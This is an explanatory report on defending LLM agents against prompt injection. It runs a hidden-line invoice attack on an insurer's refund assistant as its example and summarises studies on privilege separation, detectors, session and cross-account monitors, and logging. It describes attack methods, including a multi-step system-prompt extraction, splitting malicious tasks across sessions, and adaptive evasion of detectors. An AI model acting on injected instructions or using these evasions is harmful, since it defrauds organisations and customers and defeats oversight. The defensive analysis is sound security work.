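Under a rule that David C borrows from an exchange on X between the programmer Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. A garage, for example, has no right to order refunds, so an assistant should lose that right when it opens the garage's invoice. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) is stricter, requiring that once an agent has read untrusted text, it must be impossible for that text to trigger any action with harmful side effects.

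Taken literally, this would stop the insurer from automating any refunds, because the invoice is the reason for paying. The insurer can come close by combining weaker measures, each of which still leaves an attacker something to gain. The sums below are invented.

| Measure | What it prevents | What a successful injection can still do |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has only the tools that claims work needs | Emailing customer files to outsiders, changing the bank details on file | Request a refund to the garage's account |
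| Code accepts only the account on the customer's file | The refund to the garage | Pay the customer money they are not owed, which suits a customer who wrote the hidden line |
| Code limits refunds to £100 per claim and £5,000 a day | A large loss from one message | Take many small refunds, and make honest customers wait once the daily limit is reached |
| A model without tools reads the invoice and returns only the total, date and invoice number | Instructions in the invoice reaching the part of the system that requests refunds | Report a false total or date |
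| A person approves every refund above £50 | Larger refunds that look wrong to the reviewer | Stay below £50, or get past a tired reviewer |

The fourth measure makes the hidden line nearly worthless, since the garage could get the same result by printing a false total in black ink. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues make a similar point about a system in which a model only reports whether each file is an invoice. A malicious file can trick the model into answering yes, but a file containing an actual invoice would get the same answer. An insurer already has procedures for false invoices, so it knows how to handle an injection that achieves no more than a false invoice would.

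Some evidence suggests that dividing the work like this is effective. *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw* (2026) describes a test with 649 attacks that had all succeeded against a single undivided agent. When one agent read untrusted text and a separate agent had the tools, only two of the attacks (0.31%) succeeded. Passing information in a structured format without separating the agents let 14.18% succeed. The two measures together stopped all of the attacks. But new attacks designed for the divided version might succeed more often.

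Limiting which tools an agent has does not control how it uses them. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if an assistant may send email, an injection can still leak data in a plausible email. CaMeL, a design from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich, therefore also checks what goes into each tool call. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes it, one model receives only the trusted request and writes a short program for the task. A second model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted documents and extracts values from them. The software running the program labels each value with its source and who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks the labels against a policy and allows or denies the call. The insurer's policy could allow a call that uses a total from an invoice, but deny one that uses an account number from an invoice.

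Programmers have to write such checks carefully. For example, a check that the customer's account number appears in the payee field would pass a request that lists two accounts. *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) collected 33 attack variants, many of which used tricks like this. Of these, 27 would have got past a list of permitted tools, 18 past simple checks on the contents of each call, 6 past stricter checks, and 1 past permissions tied to the user's specific task.

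They also ran 156 attacks per defence on agents built from two small open-weight models. With the larger, 7-billion-parameter model, attacks succeeded 86% of the time without a defence. The tool list reduced this to 67%, the checks on contents to just over 20%, and task-specific permissions to 8%. Under task-specific permissions, the model still proposed the attacker's action in 84% of cases. All the remaining successes came from one task, in which the attacker put false content into a status report that the agent was allowed to write. Stricter checks on the fields of a tool call would not have stopped these attacks.

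The same experiment offers some support for screening. Marking untrusted text and adding a detector stopped every attack on the larger model without reducing its performance on ordinary tasks. On the smaller model, this combination let 10% of attacks succeed, compared with 1% for task-specific permissions, and the agent completed fewer harmless tasks. However, the researchers used a fixed set of attacks and did not try to adapt them to the detector.

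### Human approval

In the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), six security agencies from five countries, including the UK Centre, recommend human approval for high-impact actions. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need it. Otherwise an injection could give the agent a reason why a particular refund, for example, needs no approval.

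Reviewers make mistakes, and an attacker may get several chances. If a reviewer independently catches 90% of bad requests, then

chance that at least one of n bad requests gets through = 1 − 0.9^n

which is 10% for one request and about 65% for ten. Aljumaily and colleagues simulated a fully hijacked agent that kept asking, with human approval and no checks in code. It obtained a seriously harmful action in 93% of runs even when the reviewers never tired, and in every run when they did. Allowing only one request for approval per task cut this to 17%. These figures rest on assumptions about reviewers, not on observations of them, but the arithmetic is a good reason to limit repeated requests and to have code reject the worst ones before a person sees them.

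### Nine defences against a persistent attacker

Deep, Emmons and colleagues (2026) report what seems to be the strongest experimental evidence for this view in *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*. They put three secrets into a chatbot's system prompt: an authentication token, a database access ID and an escalation code. A second language model then tried to extract them, writing ten attacks per round for up to 500 rounds. It kept and rewrote the most successful attempts, and tried new approaches when it got stuck. In one case the chatbot refused to output its "system prompt" for review, but revealed part of it when the attacker asked for "prompt instructions". The attacker then said that a junior developer had written some instructions and asked the chatbot to compare them with its own, and the chatbot revealed almost everything.

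Each secret in a reply added 0.3 to the leak score. The chatbot's name added 0.1, and each run of seven or more words copied from the system prompt added 0.05. The researchers counted a defence as broken when the score reached 0.9. They tested nine configurations with more than 20,000 attacks.

| Defence | Round in which it broke | Highest score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 1.0 |
| Input screening (pattern rules and a language model as classifier) | 39 | 0.9 or more |
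| Security rules in the system prompt | 49 | 0.9 or more |
| Tags marking the user's text as data | 84 | 0.9 or more |
| Priority levels for instructions | 247 | 0.9 or more |
| Security rules at both ends of the prompt | 277 | 0.9 or more |
| All of these defences together | not in 500 rounds | 0.1 |
| Output filter | not in 500 rounds | 0 |
| All of these defences plus the output filter | not in 500 rounds | 0 |

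The output filter is ordinary code that blocks any reply containing text from the system prompt. Deep and colleagues tested the two configurations that include the filter, running each three times, and report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although six runs of 5,000 would total 30,000. Without the filter, the combined defences leaked something in 23 of 5,000 attacks.

The result is less impressive than it looks, because the filter and the scoring both search for exact text. If the model spelled a secret out letter by letter or encoded it in base64, the filter would let it pass and the scoring would record no leak, a weakness Deep and colleagues acknowledge. The score of zero therefore shows mainly that the filter blocks exact copies, which is still useful when the secret is a password. The headline result also understates how well the combined defences did without the filter. Their worst score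 was 0.1, and a single leaked secret counts for 0.3, so they let out no exact copy of a secret either.

Input screening was the first of the added defences to break, but its classifier was a general-purpose model, so the result may not apply to detectors trained for the job, such as Anthropic's. The output filter is also a detector, but its task is much easier than most because it looks for a short list of known strings, whereas an input screen has to recognise any wording an attacker might invent.

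All the attacks were single messages from a user, and the chatbot had no tools and read no outside documents, so the experiment can't show how well these defences would protect an agent that pays refunds. The operator of such an agent has no list of forbidden strings that covers every refund a customer is not owed. The closest equivalent is the account number check, which, like the filter, works because the insurer knows the right answer in advance. Deep and colleagues, most of whom work for a company that sells AI security testing, also recommend keeping secrets out of prompts altogether, which prevents the model from leaking them.

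### What detection is still for

People who argue for limiting damage still want to look for attacks. Guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, for example, includes prompt injection filters among the input controls that can "partially mitigate" the risk.

Detection also alerts the organisation to attempted attacks. David C wants designers to work out beforehand what an attacker might be after and what normal operation looks like, and to log enough to spot departures from it. Restrictions make this easier. When the payment software blocks a refund to an unfamiliar account, no money is lost, and the insurer learns that something odd has reached the assistant. Honest claims should seldom trigger a block, so a blocked refund is probably a more reliable warning than a suspicious sentence in an email. Staff can trace it to the invoice and check everything else the garage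 has sent.

In interim advice from August 2026, reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems*, the Centre tells organisations to make sure they can halt an agent immediately, if necessary by cutting its network access. This is of little use if nobody notices a reason to halt the agent. The Centre also recommends short-lived credentials, which limit how long an attacker can exploit an agent's access if the attack is detected late.

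### What restrictions cost and what they miss

Those who favour screening can reply that a tightly restricted agent can do little useful work. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a customer service bot that only chooses from a fixed list of actions, such as sending a link to the customer's last order. The bot never reads the results of those actions, so instructions injected into them can't affect it, but it also can't read an invoice. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners go further and advise using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which would exclude much of what companies want them for.

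Measured losses in task completion vary widely. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks in AgentDojo, a standard test for agents, compared with 84% for an undefended system. Their own experiment used Progent, which applies rules to each tool call. Progent cut attack success from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the system made about 15 times as many calls to language models. The agent was a weak 7-billion-parameter model, so a stronger model might lose less.

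AgentDojo may understate how much defences such as CaMeL reduce an agent's usefulness. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, note that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require an agent to change its plan in response to what it finds. The rest are easy for a system that, like CaMeL, fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted. Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a checkout page asking the user to log in first. On these tasks, CaMeL and other defences that depend on an initial plan lost much of their usefulness. Progent did too, because it is hard to write accurate permissions for a large set of tools.

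But screening did no better in that test. Two downloadable detectors, ProtectAI and PIGuard, flagged helpful instructions as hostile so often that the agent could complete almost nothing, while Prompt Guard 2 let too many attacks through. Part of the problem is that some tasks require the assistant to act on a stranger's text, as when a user asks it to read an email and add any meeting it mentions to the calendar. Narisetty and colleagues think the deepest open problem in the field is working out which of these tasks anyone can secure.

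The second reply, which is harder to answer, is that restrictions on actions do nothing about harm that lies in the text. The garage's hidden line could make the assistant tell the customer that the policy doesn't cover windscreens, or give out a fraudster's telephone number for queries, without any unusual tool call. The insurer could allow only replies from a set of approved templates, but then the assistant couldn't explain anything unexpected. With jailbreaks there is often no action to restrict, because the harm is in the answer itself, and no list of exact strings covers all the ways of giving it. The provider needs a model that refuses or a detector that can classify text by its meaning.

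## The case for watching actions and accounts as well as text

Screening checks a piece of text, and restrictions apply to a single action. Security operations teams also look at activity over time, because they are used to intruders who log in with stolen passwords and use ordinary office software. For example, one successful log-in is unremarkable, but two to the same account from different continents within an hour are suspicious.

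Attacks on AI systems can also look ordinary at each step. MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a catalogue of such attacks kept by a US nonprofit research organisation, describes criminals who used stolen cloud credentials to sell access to other companies' language models. The security company Sysdig put the worst-case cost to a victim at $46,000 a day for a single model. The prompts could all have been innocent, because the crime was using the accounts without permission.

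In another ATLAS case, researchers at the security company Zenity built a customer service agent as a test target and emailed it instructions. The agent looked up private customer records and emailed them out. Its job included both looking up customers and sending emails, so the warning sign was the sequence of an outside message, a search of customer records and an email containing the results.

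### Scoring a whole session

A session is everything that happens in one conversation or task. The software gives each session an identifier and attaches it to every message, document and tool call, so a detector can put the events in order and score them together.

The simplest method is to add up the scores of the steps. The detector in *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2026) scores each step by how the model state changes, and keeps a running total:

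session score after step n = score of step 1 + score of step 2 + … + score of step n

An operator who accepts false alarms on 1% of harmless sessions sets the alarm threshold at the level that only 1% of those sessions exceed. Several mildly suspicious steps can together raise an alarm that none would raise alone. When an alarm occurs, the system finds the highest-scoring step so far, adds a reminder about it to the model's input, and makes the model try again before its next action.

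Long harmless sessions also build up a high total, because ordinary tool use changes the model state too. The researchers therefore subtracted the ordinary changes and measured the result by AUROC, the chance that a random attack scores higher than a random harmless session (0.5 is no better than guessing). Subtracting only the average change gave an AUROC of 0.750, and removing one more pattern of ordinary variation raised it to 0.912.

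The insurer can't read the model state, but it can record tool calls at the gateway, the point where they leave the assistant for other software. *TraceAegis* (2025) uses only the inputs, outputs and order of these calls. Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, tested how much of that record a detector needs. A network given little more than tool names and response lengths reached an AUROC of 0.64. The same type of network reached 0.917 with embeddings of each tool's inputs and outputs. A simpler classifier using the same embeddings reached 0.975, with a detection rate of about 93% and a false alarm rate of 7%. An insurer that logs only which tools ran would lose most of this detection performance.

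These figures may overstate the detector's accuracy. All the attacks came from one language model and the harmless sessions from eight, so the detector may have learned to recognise that model's style. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best AUROC was 0.784. Zavrak also found that the tool-name version appeared to score 0.898 when the same tasks appeared in both training and testing, because it could memorise which tools each task normally used. A buyer should ask whether a seller's test used tasks that were not in the training data.

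The windscreen claim would be hard for this detector to catch because a changed account number is a small difference in a long session. A version of the detector caught 37% of attacks that changed only a tool's input, such as one file path, and 87% of those that also falsified the tool's response. The account check described earlier would flag the changed account number immediately.

### Linking accounts

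Attackers can also divide the work among accounts so that no single session contains enough evidence to reveal the attack. In a 2025 campaign against thirty targets, the attackers gave Anthropic's coding agent small tasks that resembled defensive security work. Anthropic identified the campaign by piecing together separate sessions. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that connects sessions in this way on live traffic.

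An ordinary monitor gives each request a suspicion score. The system then makes an embedding of the conversation so far and compares it with the centres of existing clusters, which are groups of similar conversations from all accounts. This is much faster than comparing it with every past conversation. The system adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close. If the request looks suspicious on its own, or the highest scores in its cluster total more than a threshold, a language model reads the related conversations together and decides whether to refuse the request.

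Brown and colleagues hid simulated cyberattacks in harmless traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor refused any of its requests.

| Harmless conversations per hostile one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | One conversation at a time | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Across accounts | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
| 100 | One conversation at a time | 55% | 1.47% |
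| 100 | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |

About 99% of requests took hardly any longer than with the ordinary monitor. The improvement was moderate, and performance fell as harmless traffic grew. A large provider probably has far more than 100 harmless conversations for each hostile one.

Six testers, who could see the monitor's scores and clusters, then spent two months attacking it. They found that renaming files or changing vocabulary could spread one attack over several clusters, so the researchers made the monitor check related clusters together. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who switched accounts kept trying variants of the same prompt. Some testers tried to inject instructions into the language model that reads the clusters, so the monitor itself needs protection. The defence caught these attempts in 528 of 644 sessions.

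The insurer can link some conversations without embeddings. If four customers' refunds go to one account, an exact match on the account number links them, however different the conversations were.

### Learning what is normal

To notice unusual behaviour, a detector needs a record of usual behaviour. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) keeps a separate one for each identity, such as a person, device or service, because what is normal for a payroll clerk may be alarming for a chatbot. It flags pairings that never occurred during the learning period, such as a service contacting a new destination. It also flags unusual volumes with a z-score:

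z = (current count − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

If the claims assistant normally makes 200 refunds a day, with a standard deviation of 20, then a day with 300 has a z-score of 5. A third method describes each hour by several numbers, including actions, refusals, destinations and the share of activity outside working hours, and looks for hours that are easy to separate from the rest. It could pick out an hour in which each number is only slightly unusual but the combination is rare.

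A monitor's accuracy can depend heavily on what it compares each answer with. In *Grading the Graders*, Yin (2026) monitored a language model's answers for statistical signs that it had followed injected instructions. The first version of the monitor compared all answers with one overall baseline. It did fairly well on held-out data, but its false alarm rate was 92% under a realistic variety of inputs. A normal answer to one question can look very odd beside answers to other questions.

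Yin then compared each answer only with the baseline for the same test prompt. The false alarm rate fell to 30%, and the detector still caught every strong attack. Adding embeddings brought detection of weaker attacks to 75% without more false alarms. But when the model carried out an injected instruction and left no trace in its output, detection stayed at 60% whichever features Yin used.

This was a small study of one model family on synthetic data, and Yin calls its empirical content intentionally modest. Even the better false alarm rate would give the insurer 30,000 false alarms a day. Real customers don't send fixed test prompts, so the insurer would have to group messages by type of request, which might work less well. The 60% result is a good argument for recording tool calls, since a fraudulent refund must appear in those records even if the reply to the customer is faultless.

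Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to spot AI systems that have escaped human control, considered this kind of anomaly detection the best available way to find threats nobody has seen before. They reported that its record in cybersecurity is mixed, and that hand-written patterns have historically worked better. This suggests that the insurer should write a few specific rules first.

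### What to log

Any rule depends on what has been logged. Besides the inputs, outputs and tool use that David C wants logged, MITRE advises recording an agent's intermediate steps, data access and identity. OpenTelemetry, an open standard for recording what software does, provides common names for many of these fields, so tools from different companies can read the same log. The table matches names from OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* list to the windscreen claim.

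| What to record | Field name | What it makes visible |
|---|---|---|
| Time and session | `gen_ai.conversation.id`, plus the time on each record | The refund request came seconds after the assistant opened the invoice |
| User | None in this list | Which customer's claim the assistant was working on, and with whose authority |
| Agent | `gen_ai.agent.id`, `gen_ai.agent.version` | Which assistant acted, if the insurer has several |
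| Source of each retrieved text | `gen_ai.data_source.id`, `gen_ai.retrieval.documents` | The invoice was among the texts the assistant read |
| Model version | `gen_ai.response.model` | Whether the trouble began with a model update |
| Prompt version | `gen_ai.prompt.name`, `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Whether somebody had changed the standing instructions |
| Tool call and arguments | `gen_ai.tool.name`, `gen_ai.tool.call.arguments` | The amount and the account number |
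| Detector score | `riskScore` (Microsoft) | Whether a detector nearly flagged the invoice |
| Decision | `policyDecisionType` (Microsoft) | Whether the system allowed or blocked the step |

The insurer has to fill some gaps in the standard. OpenTelemetry recommends recording at least an identifier and a relevance score for each retrieved document. That minimum doesn't include the document's author, which the rule below depends on. The standard also defines a field for the prompt's name but none for its version number. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* has the status "Development", so the names it defines may change.

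The last two rows come from Microsoft's *Interface GuardrailFinding*, which also has fields for the policy that led to the finding and its version. Microsoft's Python library places each detector's record under the record of the model call or tool call it protects, and one call can have several such records. An investigator can therefore see that one detector passed the invoice and another flagged the payment. The library stores the text a detector examined only if the developer turns this on. By default, the insurer might know that an invoice scored 0.4 without being able to read its text.

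OWASP's *Input threats*, guidance from a nonprofit software security foundation, adds several things to record, including whether a person approved an action and what an agent writes to its long-term memory. A hostile instruction stored there could take effect weeks later. OWASP also recommends keeping the logs where the agent can't alter them. An agent's stated reasoning can be useful evidence, but it is also model output and may not describe what led to the action.

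Full records contain a lot of personal data, which raises privacy and access questions. OWASP suggests hashing or summarising arguments where necessary. A hash is a code computed from a value, and the same value always gives the same code, so the insurer could replace account numbers with hashes and still see that four refunds went to the same account.

### From the log to an alert

The assistant's software produces a record for each step and sends it to the organisation's central log system, such as Splunk or Datadog. A saved query searches the incoming records for suspicious combinations and opens an alert for each one in the queue that the security team already uses for stolen passwords and malware. OWASP recommends using this existing process and says each alert should include an identifier, the time, the type of threat, the likely source, the severity and the surrounding request and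 response. Suggested next steps also help, because the person on duty may never have dealt with a prompt injection.

The insurer should check when the records arrive. According to NVIDIA's *Span Reference*, the default engine of its NeMo Guardrails library assembles OpenTelemetry records only after a request is complete. A query on those records therefore runs too late to stop a payment the assistant made during the request. To hold the payment, the rule has to run inside the payment software or at the gateway.

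An agent can also keep acting while someone reads the alert. OWASP therefore wants responses to apply to the whole session, for instance by withdrawing the agent's credentials, and to work without the agent's cooperation.

### A rule for the insurer

MITRE recommends limiting an agent's tools, or requiring confirmation, once untrusted text has entered its input. Doing this for every claim with an attachment would create a lot of work. If the insurer lets customers give new bank details in the chat, it can't simply refuse every account that is not on file, but it can use a narrower rule and check for refunds to a new account soon after the assistant has read an outside document.

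1. When the assistant opens a document from outside the insurer, mark the claim with the document's identifier, its sender and the time.
2. When the assistant requests a refund, check whether the account is on the customer's file or on the list of approved garages. If it is, the rule ends here.
3. If the account is new, check whether the claim has a mark from the past seven days. If it has none, leave the refund to the ordinary payment checks.
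4. If it has one, hold the refund and send an alert with the document, the tool call and all detector scores.
5. Search the past 30 days for requests to pay the same account on other customers' claims. If there are any, make the alert urgent.
6. Have a reviewer release or cancel the refund and record the reason.

The mark should be attached to the claim rather than the conversation. Otherwise, an attacker could evade it by using the hidden line to make the assistant wait until the customer next writes.

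In the windscreen claim, the assistant opens the invoice at 10:02:03, and the rule marks the claim. A text classifier gives the invoice 0.4, below its threshold of 0.8. Six seconds later the assistant requests a refund of £85 to an account that is on neither list, and the rule holds it. The reviewer compares the text extracted from the PDF with the page as displayed, finds an extra line and cancels the refund. The search finds two more held refunds to the same account. The team now has three real attacks that its classifier missed, which it can use to improve the classifier.

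The next alert is false. A customer has changed banks, attaches a letter from the new bank and asks for the refund to go there. The rule holds the refund because the letter came from outside and the account is new. The reviewer rings the customer on the number already on file, confirms the change and releases the refund, perhaps a day late. It may be better for the insurer to give such alerts a lower priority than to prevent them by exempting any account number the customer typed, because a thief who had taken over the customer's login could type one too.

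The rule misses attacks that don't end in a refund request. ATLAS describes a test in which Zenity sent an email containing false bank details for a supplier, along with instructions for Microsoft 365 Copilot. When a user asked for the supplier's details, Copilot gave the false ones with a reference that looked trustworthy. A person would then have made the transfer, so there would have been no payment call from the assistant to hold. Investigators could use a log of retrieved texts to find the email afterwards, but to prevent the transfer, the software would have to compare account numbers in replies with those on file for the supplier.

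### Fraud, malware and image classifiers

Monitoring classifiers that sort payments, files or pictures relies on changes in their inputs and decisions, because there are no conversations to follow. Felipe Almeida, writing for the digital bank Nubank, recommends plotting the average and extreme values of each input over time, with separate plots for groups such as phone and browser users. If most customers use phones, a sudden change among browser users can disappear in the overall average.

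Decisions need to be monitored separately from scores. Almeida gives the example of a fictitious car insurer whose claim approvals suddenly rise while the model's average score stays flat. Attackers may have moved their claims just far enough to cross the approval threshold, which hardly affects the average. One of his suggested alerts goes off if the rate of denied card purchases over six hours is more than 20% below the rate at the same time a week earlier. This comparison allows for normal shopping patterns, though a public holiday could still set off the alert. A bank can respond by using a feature flag, a switch that changes live software without a new release, to tighten the approval threshold or bring in a backup model that doesn't use the exploited input.

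Repeated near-identical queries are another sign of an attack, because an attacker who doesn't know how a model works has to experiment. OWASP estimates that evading a model this way takes thousands of queries. A monitor can compare each new file or image with recent ones from the same account and flag long runs of small variations. Rate limits give the monitor more time to detect the attack. At one query a minute, an attack that needs 10,000 queries takes about a week. An attacker with many accounts can go faster, so OWASP also suggests a limit on total use.

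Looking for suspicious runs of queries fails if the attacker practises on another model. In an exercise recorded in ATLAS, researchers at Palo Alto Networks tried to evade a detector of network traffic from malware. They used a published paper to build a model similar to the company's own, then altered their samples until that model no longer detected them. An outsider who did the same would send the real detector only the finished sample, so its logs would contain no such run.

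Several detectors that check different things can still catch such a sample. The phishing pages with altered logos mentioned earlier are also in ATLAS. It records that they fooled the part of the system that compares a page's appearance with known brands. Other parts, which checked for signs such as log-in forms, still flagged them.

At the insurer, the fraud team may see the unusual refund and the security team the unusual invoice, without either team knowing what the other has seen. Mike Cunningham (2026) of MITRE points to its Fight Fraud Framework, which describes fraudsters' methods in terms that both kinds of team can use.

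### Late evidence and new systems

Much of the evidence this approach relies on arrives after the harm, too late to protect the first victim of an irreversible action. A cardholder may take weeks to notice a fraudulent payment, and a lender may wait months to learn that a borrower never meant to repay. Until then, these cases appear as successes in the fraud model's records. Zavrak's detector can classify a session only once it is complete, so he recommends it for audits and investigations, not for blocking.

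A new system also has no record of normal activity to compare against. In the first week, nearly every pairing of assistant and account is new, so flagging them all would be pointless. If the garage's invoices arrive during the learning period, the detector may learn to treat them as normal. Detectors trained on labelled sessions can also perform poorly when few labels are available. In one of Zavrak's tests, AUROC was 0.58 with 1% of the labels, 0.80 with 10% and 0.94 with all of them. A model update can change the assistant's behaviour and make part of the old baseline useless, which is another reason to log the model version.

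The insurer can use the refund rule from the first day because it needs only accurate records and a list of known accounts, with no learning period. The learned detectors also run, but their verdicts trigger no action until staff have checked a few weeks of results.

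## Do detectors catch attacks they were not built for?

Before the insurer lets its learned detectors block anything, it needs to know whether the accuracy a seller quotes will hold for attacks nobody has written yet. Most published accuracy figures come from a fixed test set, a share of the labelled texts that the developers hold back from training.

Such a test makes the detector look better than it is, because the texts held back for it resemble the ones used in training. Suppose the insurer makes 1,000 hostile invoices by pasting 20 different hidden lines into real ones, then trains a detector on 800 of them. The other 200 contain the same 20 lines, so a detector that had only memorised those lines would catch them all. The insurer would not learn how well the detector catches a hidden line that a garage wrote itself.

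A fixed test also doesn't include attacks adapted to evade the detector. The people who wrote the test attacks had never seen this detector, whereas a real attacker can see an attempt fail and change it.

### Unfamiliar texts

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, from May 2026, two researchers at the University of Nottingham trained DeBERTa on 694 prompts from three public collections. They tested it on held-back prompts from the same collections, then on three sets from other sources. They also tested LLM Guard, the downloadable toolkit, without extra training. The table gives detection rates at a fixed false alarm rate.

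| Test set | DeBERTa, 1% false alarms | DeBERTa, 5% false alarms | LLM Guard, 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-back prompts from the training collections | 74.4% | 94.5% | 27.4% |
| Harmful requests mixed with ordinary instructions | 33.7% | 52.2% | 20.6% |
| Injections mixed with harmless prompts that contain suspicious words | 35.2% | 60.0% | 0.3% |
| A larger public set of injections and harmless prompts | 9.8% | 29.3% | 33.3% |

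DeBERTa's detection rate fell by at least half on every unfamiliar set when the limit was 1%. At that limit, LLM Guard caught nothing on the set with suspicious words, but it beat DeBERTa on the last set when the limit was 5%. Buyers can't rely on a single ranking of detectors because the order depends on the traffic.

The figures are imprecise. The held-back test contained only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit on false alarms allowed none, and one difficult prompt could change the result substantially. DeBERTa's results on the set with suspicious words varied widely across three selections of training data. A detector trained on far more than 694 prompts might also perform better on new material.

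However, the test was easier than live use in one respect. The researchers used each test set's labels to find the threshold that gave 1% false alarms on that set, then measured the detection rate at that threshold. A deployer has to choose a threshold in advance, and it may produce quite a different false alarm rate when the traffic changes.

### Shortcuts in the training data

More training data doesn't help if all of it shares the same accidental clue. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, Kale and Vishwanath (2026) found such a clue in the usual way of testing activation probes. They collected about 23,000 runs on each of six open models, using AgentDojo's simulated banking, office, chat and travel applications.

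Developers usually train and test a probe on runs that contain an attack. They label the moment just after the agent reads the injected text as hostile and the other moments in those runs as harmless. But AgentDojo's injections arrive at predictable points in a conversation, and they usually make the tool's output longer. A probe can rely on either of these clues instead of the injection itself.

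To test how well position and length work as clues on their own, Kale and Vishwanath built a classifier that used only four numbers describing position in the conversation and three describing text lengths. It had no access to the wording or the model state. Its AUROC was 0.91 to 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Real probes scored 0.97 to 1.00, so most of their apparent skill could have come from position and length.

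A fairer test compares each attack with a clean twin, the same moment in the same task without the injection. Kale and Vishwanath also made look-alikes, which contain a harmless notice in the same formatting as the attack. Probes trained in the usual way flagged a median of 80% of the clean twins and 98% of the look-alikes.

The remedy was to add clean twins and look-alikes, labelled harmless, to the training data. Position, length and formatting then no longer separate the two classes, so the classifier has to rely on other features. Changing only the training data reduced the false-alarm rate on clean twins from 41–80%, depending on the model, to 4–27%. The table gives medians for the six models at the default threshold.

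| Share flagged | Usual data, familiar applications | Matched data, familiar applications | Usual data, new applications | Matched data, new applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twins | 59% | 17% | 39% | 6% |
| Harmless look-alikes | 95% | 11% | 81% | 10% |
| Harmless instructions to a human reader | 81% | 33% | 58% | 15% |
| Attacks in plain text, without special formatting | 97% | 96% | 89% | 58% |

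In familiar applications, the improvement had almost no downside. In new ones, the probe missed many more plain-text attacks, so some of the reduction in false alarms came from flagging fewer inputs overall, hostile and harmless alike.

Results also depend heavily on the threshold. Kale and Vishwanath set it to flag 1% of normal tool outputs in the training applications and counted only attacks that had actually fooled the agent. In familiar applications, the matched data raised the share caught from 91% to 95%. In new applications, the share caught with matched data was 82%, about the same as for a standard probe. When they instead set the threshold on the new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught more, 87% against 74%. Most clean twins score below a threshold that strict, so the shortcut does less harm.

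The insurer can copy the method with little effort. For each test invoice with a hidden line, it can keep the original invoice as the twin and make a look-alike by inserting a harmless sentence about payment terms in the same white text. It should still expect to test again for each new product. Kale and Vishwanath used one benchmark in which the attackers' account details recur, which may have helped the probe in familiar applications. They also did not test attackers who adapt to the probe.

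### Attackers who adapt

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested seven defences against both fixed and adaptive attacks. The defences included the downloadable detectors Prompt Guard and PIGuard, and the agents they protected were built from a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. The fixed attacks came from AgentDojo. The adaptive attacks came from automated attackers that observed what the defended agent did and revised their text accordingly.

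He and colleagues identified the most successful fixed attack and the most successful adaptive attack against each defence. Averaged over the defences, the fixed attacks succeeded 21.7% of the time and the adaptive ones 41.8%. On a Llama model the gap was smaller, at 11.5 percentage points. Some of the defences that looked strongest against fixed attacks, including PIGuard, let through up to 50% of adaptive attacks.

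Adaptation may not explain the whole gap. The fixed attacks covered 420 cases, but to save computing time, the researchers ran the adaptive attacks on only 40 of them, which they had selected as vulnerable. Some of those cases might have been easier to attack by any method. The direction of the gap is still consistent with *The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper in which Nasr and colleagues defeated twelve published defences with adaptive attacks. They still considered detectors useful within limits.

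He and colleagues argue that the defences fail because they rely on how the retrieved text looks or what it makes the model do. An attacker can keep rewriting that text but can't change the user's request, so they trained a model to check whether each action it is about to take follows from that request. An automated attacker supplied the training examples and earned extra reward for variety, so that the model would learn to resist more than one successful trick. Across the two models tested, six adaptive attacks succeeded 2.92% and 3.75% of the time on average, and none succeeded more than 10% of the time.

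The developers ran these tests on their own defence, and both models are small. The insurer's refund rule also depends on the action, not the wording.

### Attack rates by product and number of attempts

Anthropic reports tests of much stronger models in its system cards, the safety reports it publishes with each release. The table combines Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, from July, with its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, from September. Every model in the table had extended reasoning switched on.

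| Where the agent works | Model | Successful attempts without safeguards | Successful attempts with safeguards | Scenarios breached at least once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding (September) | Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40, then 18 |
| Coding (September) | Opus 5 | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40, then 11 |
| Coding (September) | Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 0.09% | 7 of 40, then 5 |
| Operating a computer through its screen (July) | Opus 5 | 0.54% | 0.25% | 1 of 14 both times |
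| Web browser (July) | Opus 5 | 3.70% | 0% | 11 of 129, then 0 |
| Web browser (July) | Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 0% | 71 of 129, then 0 |

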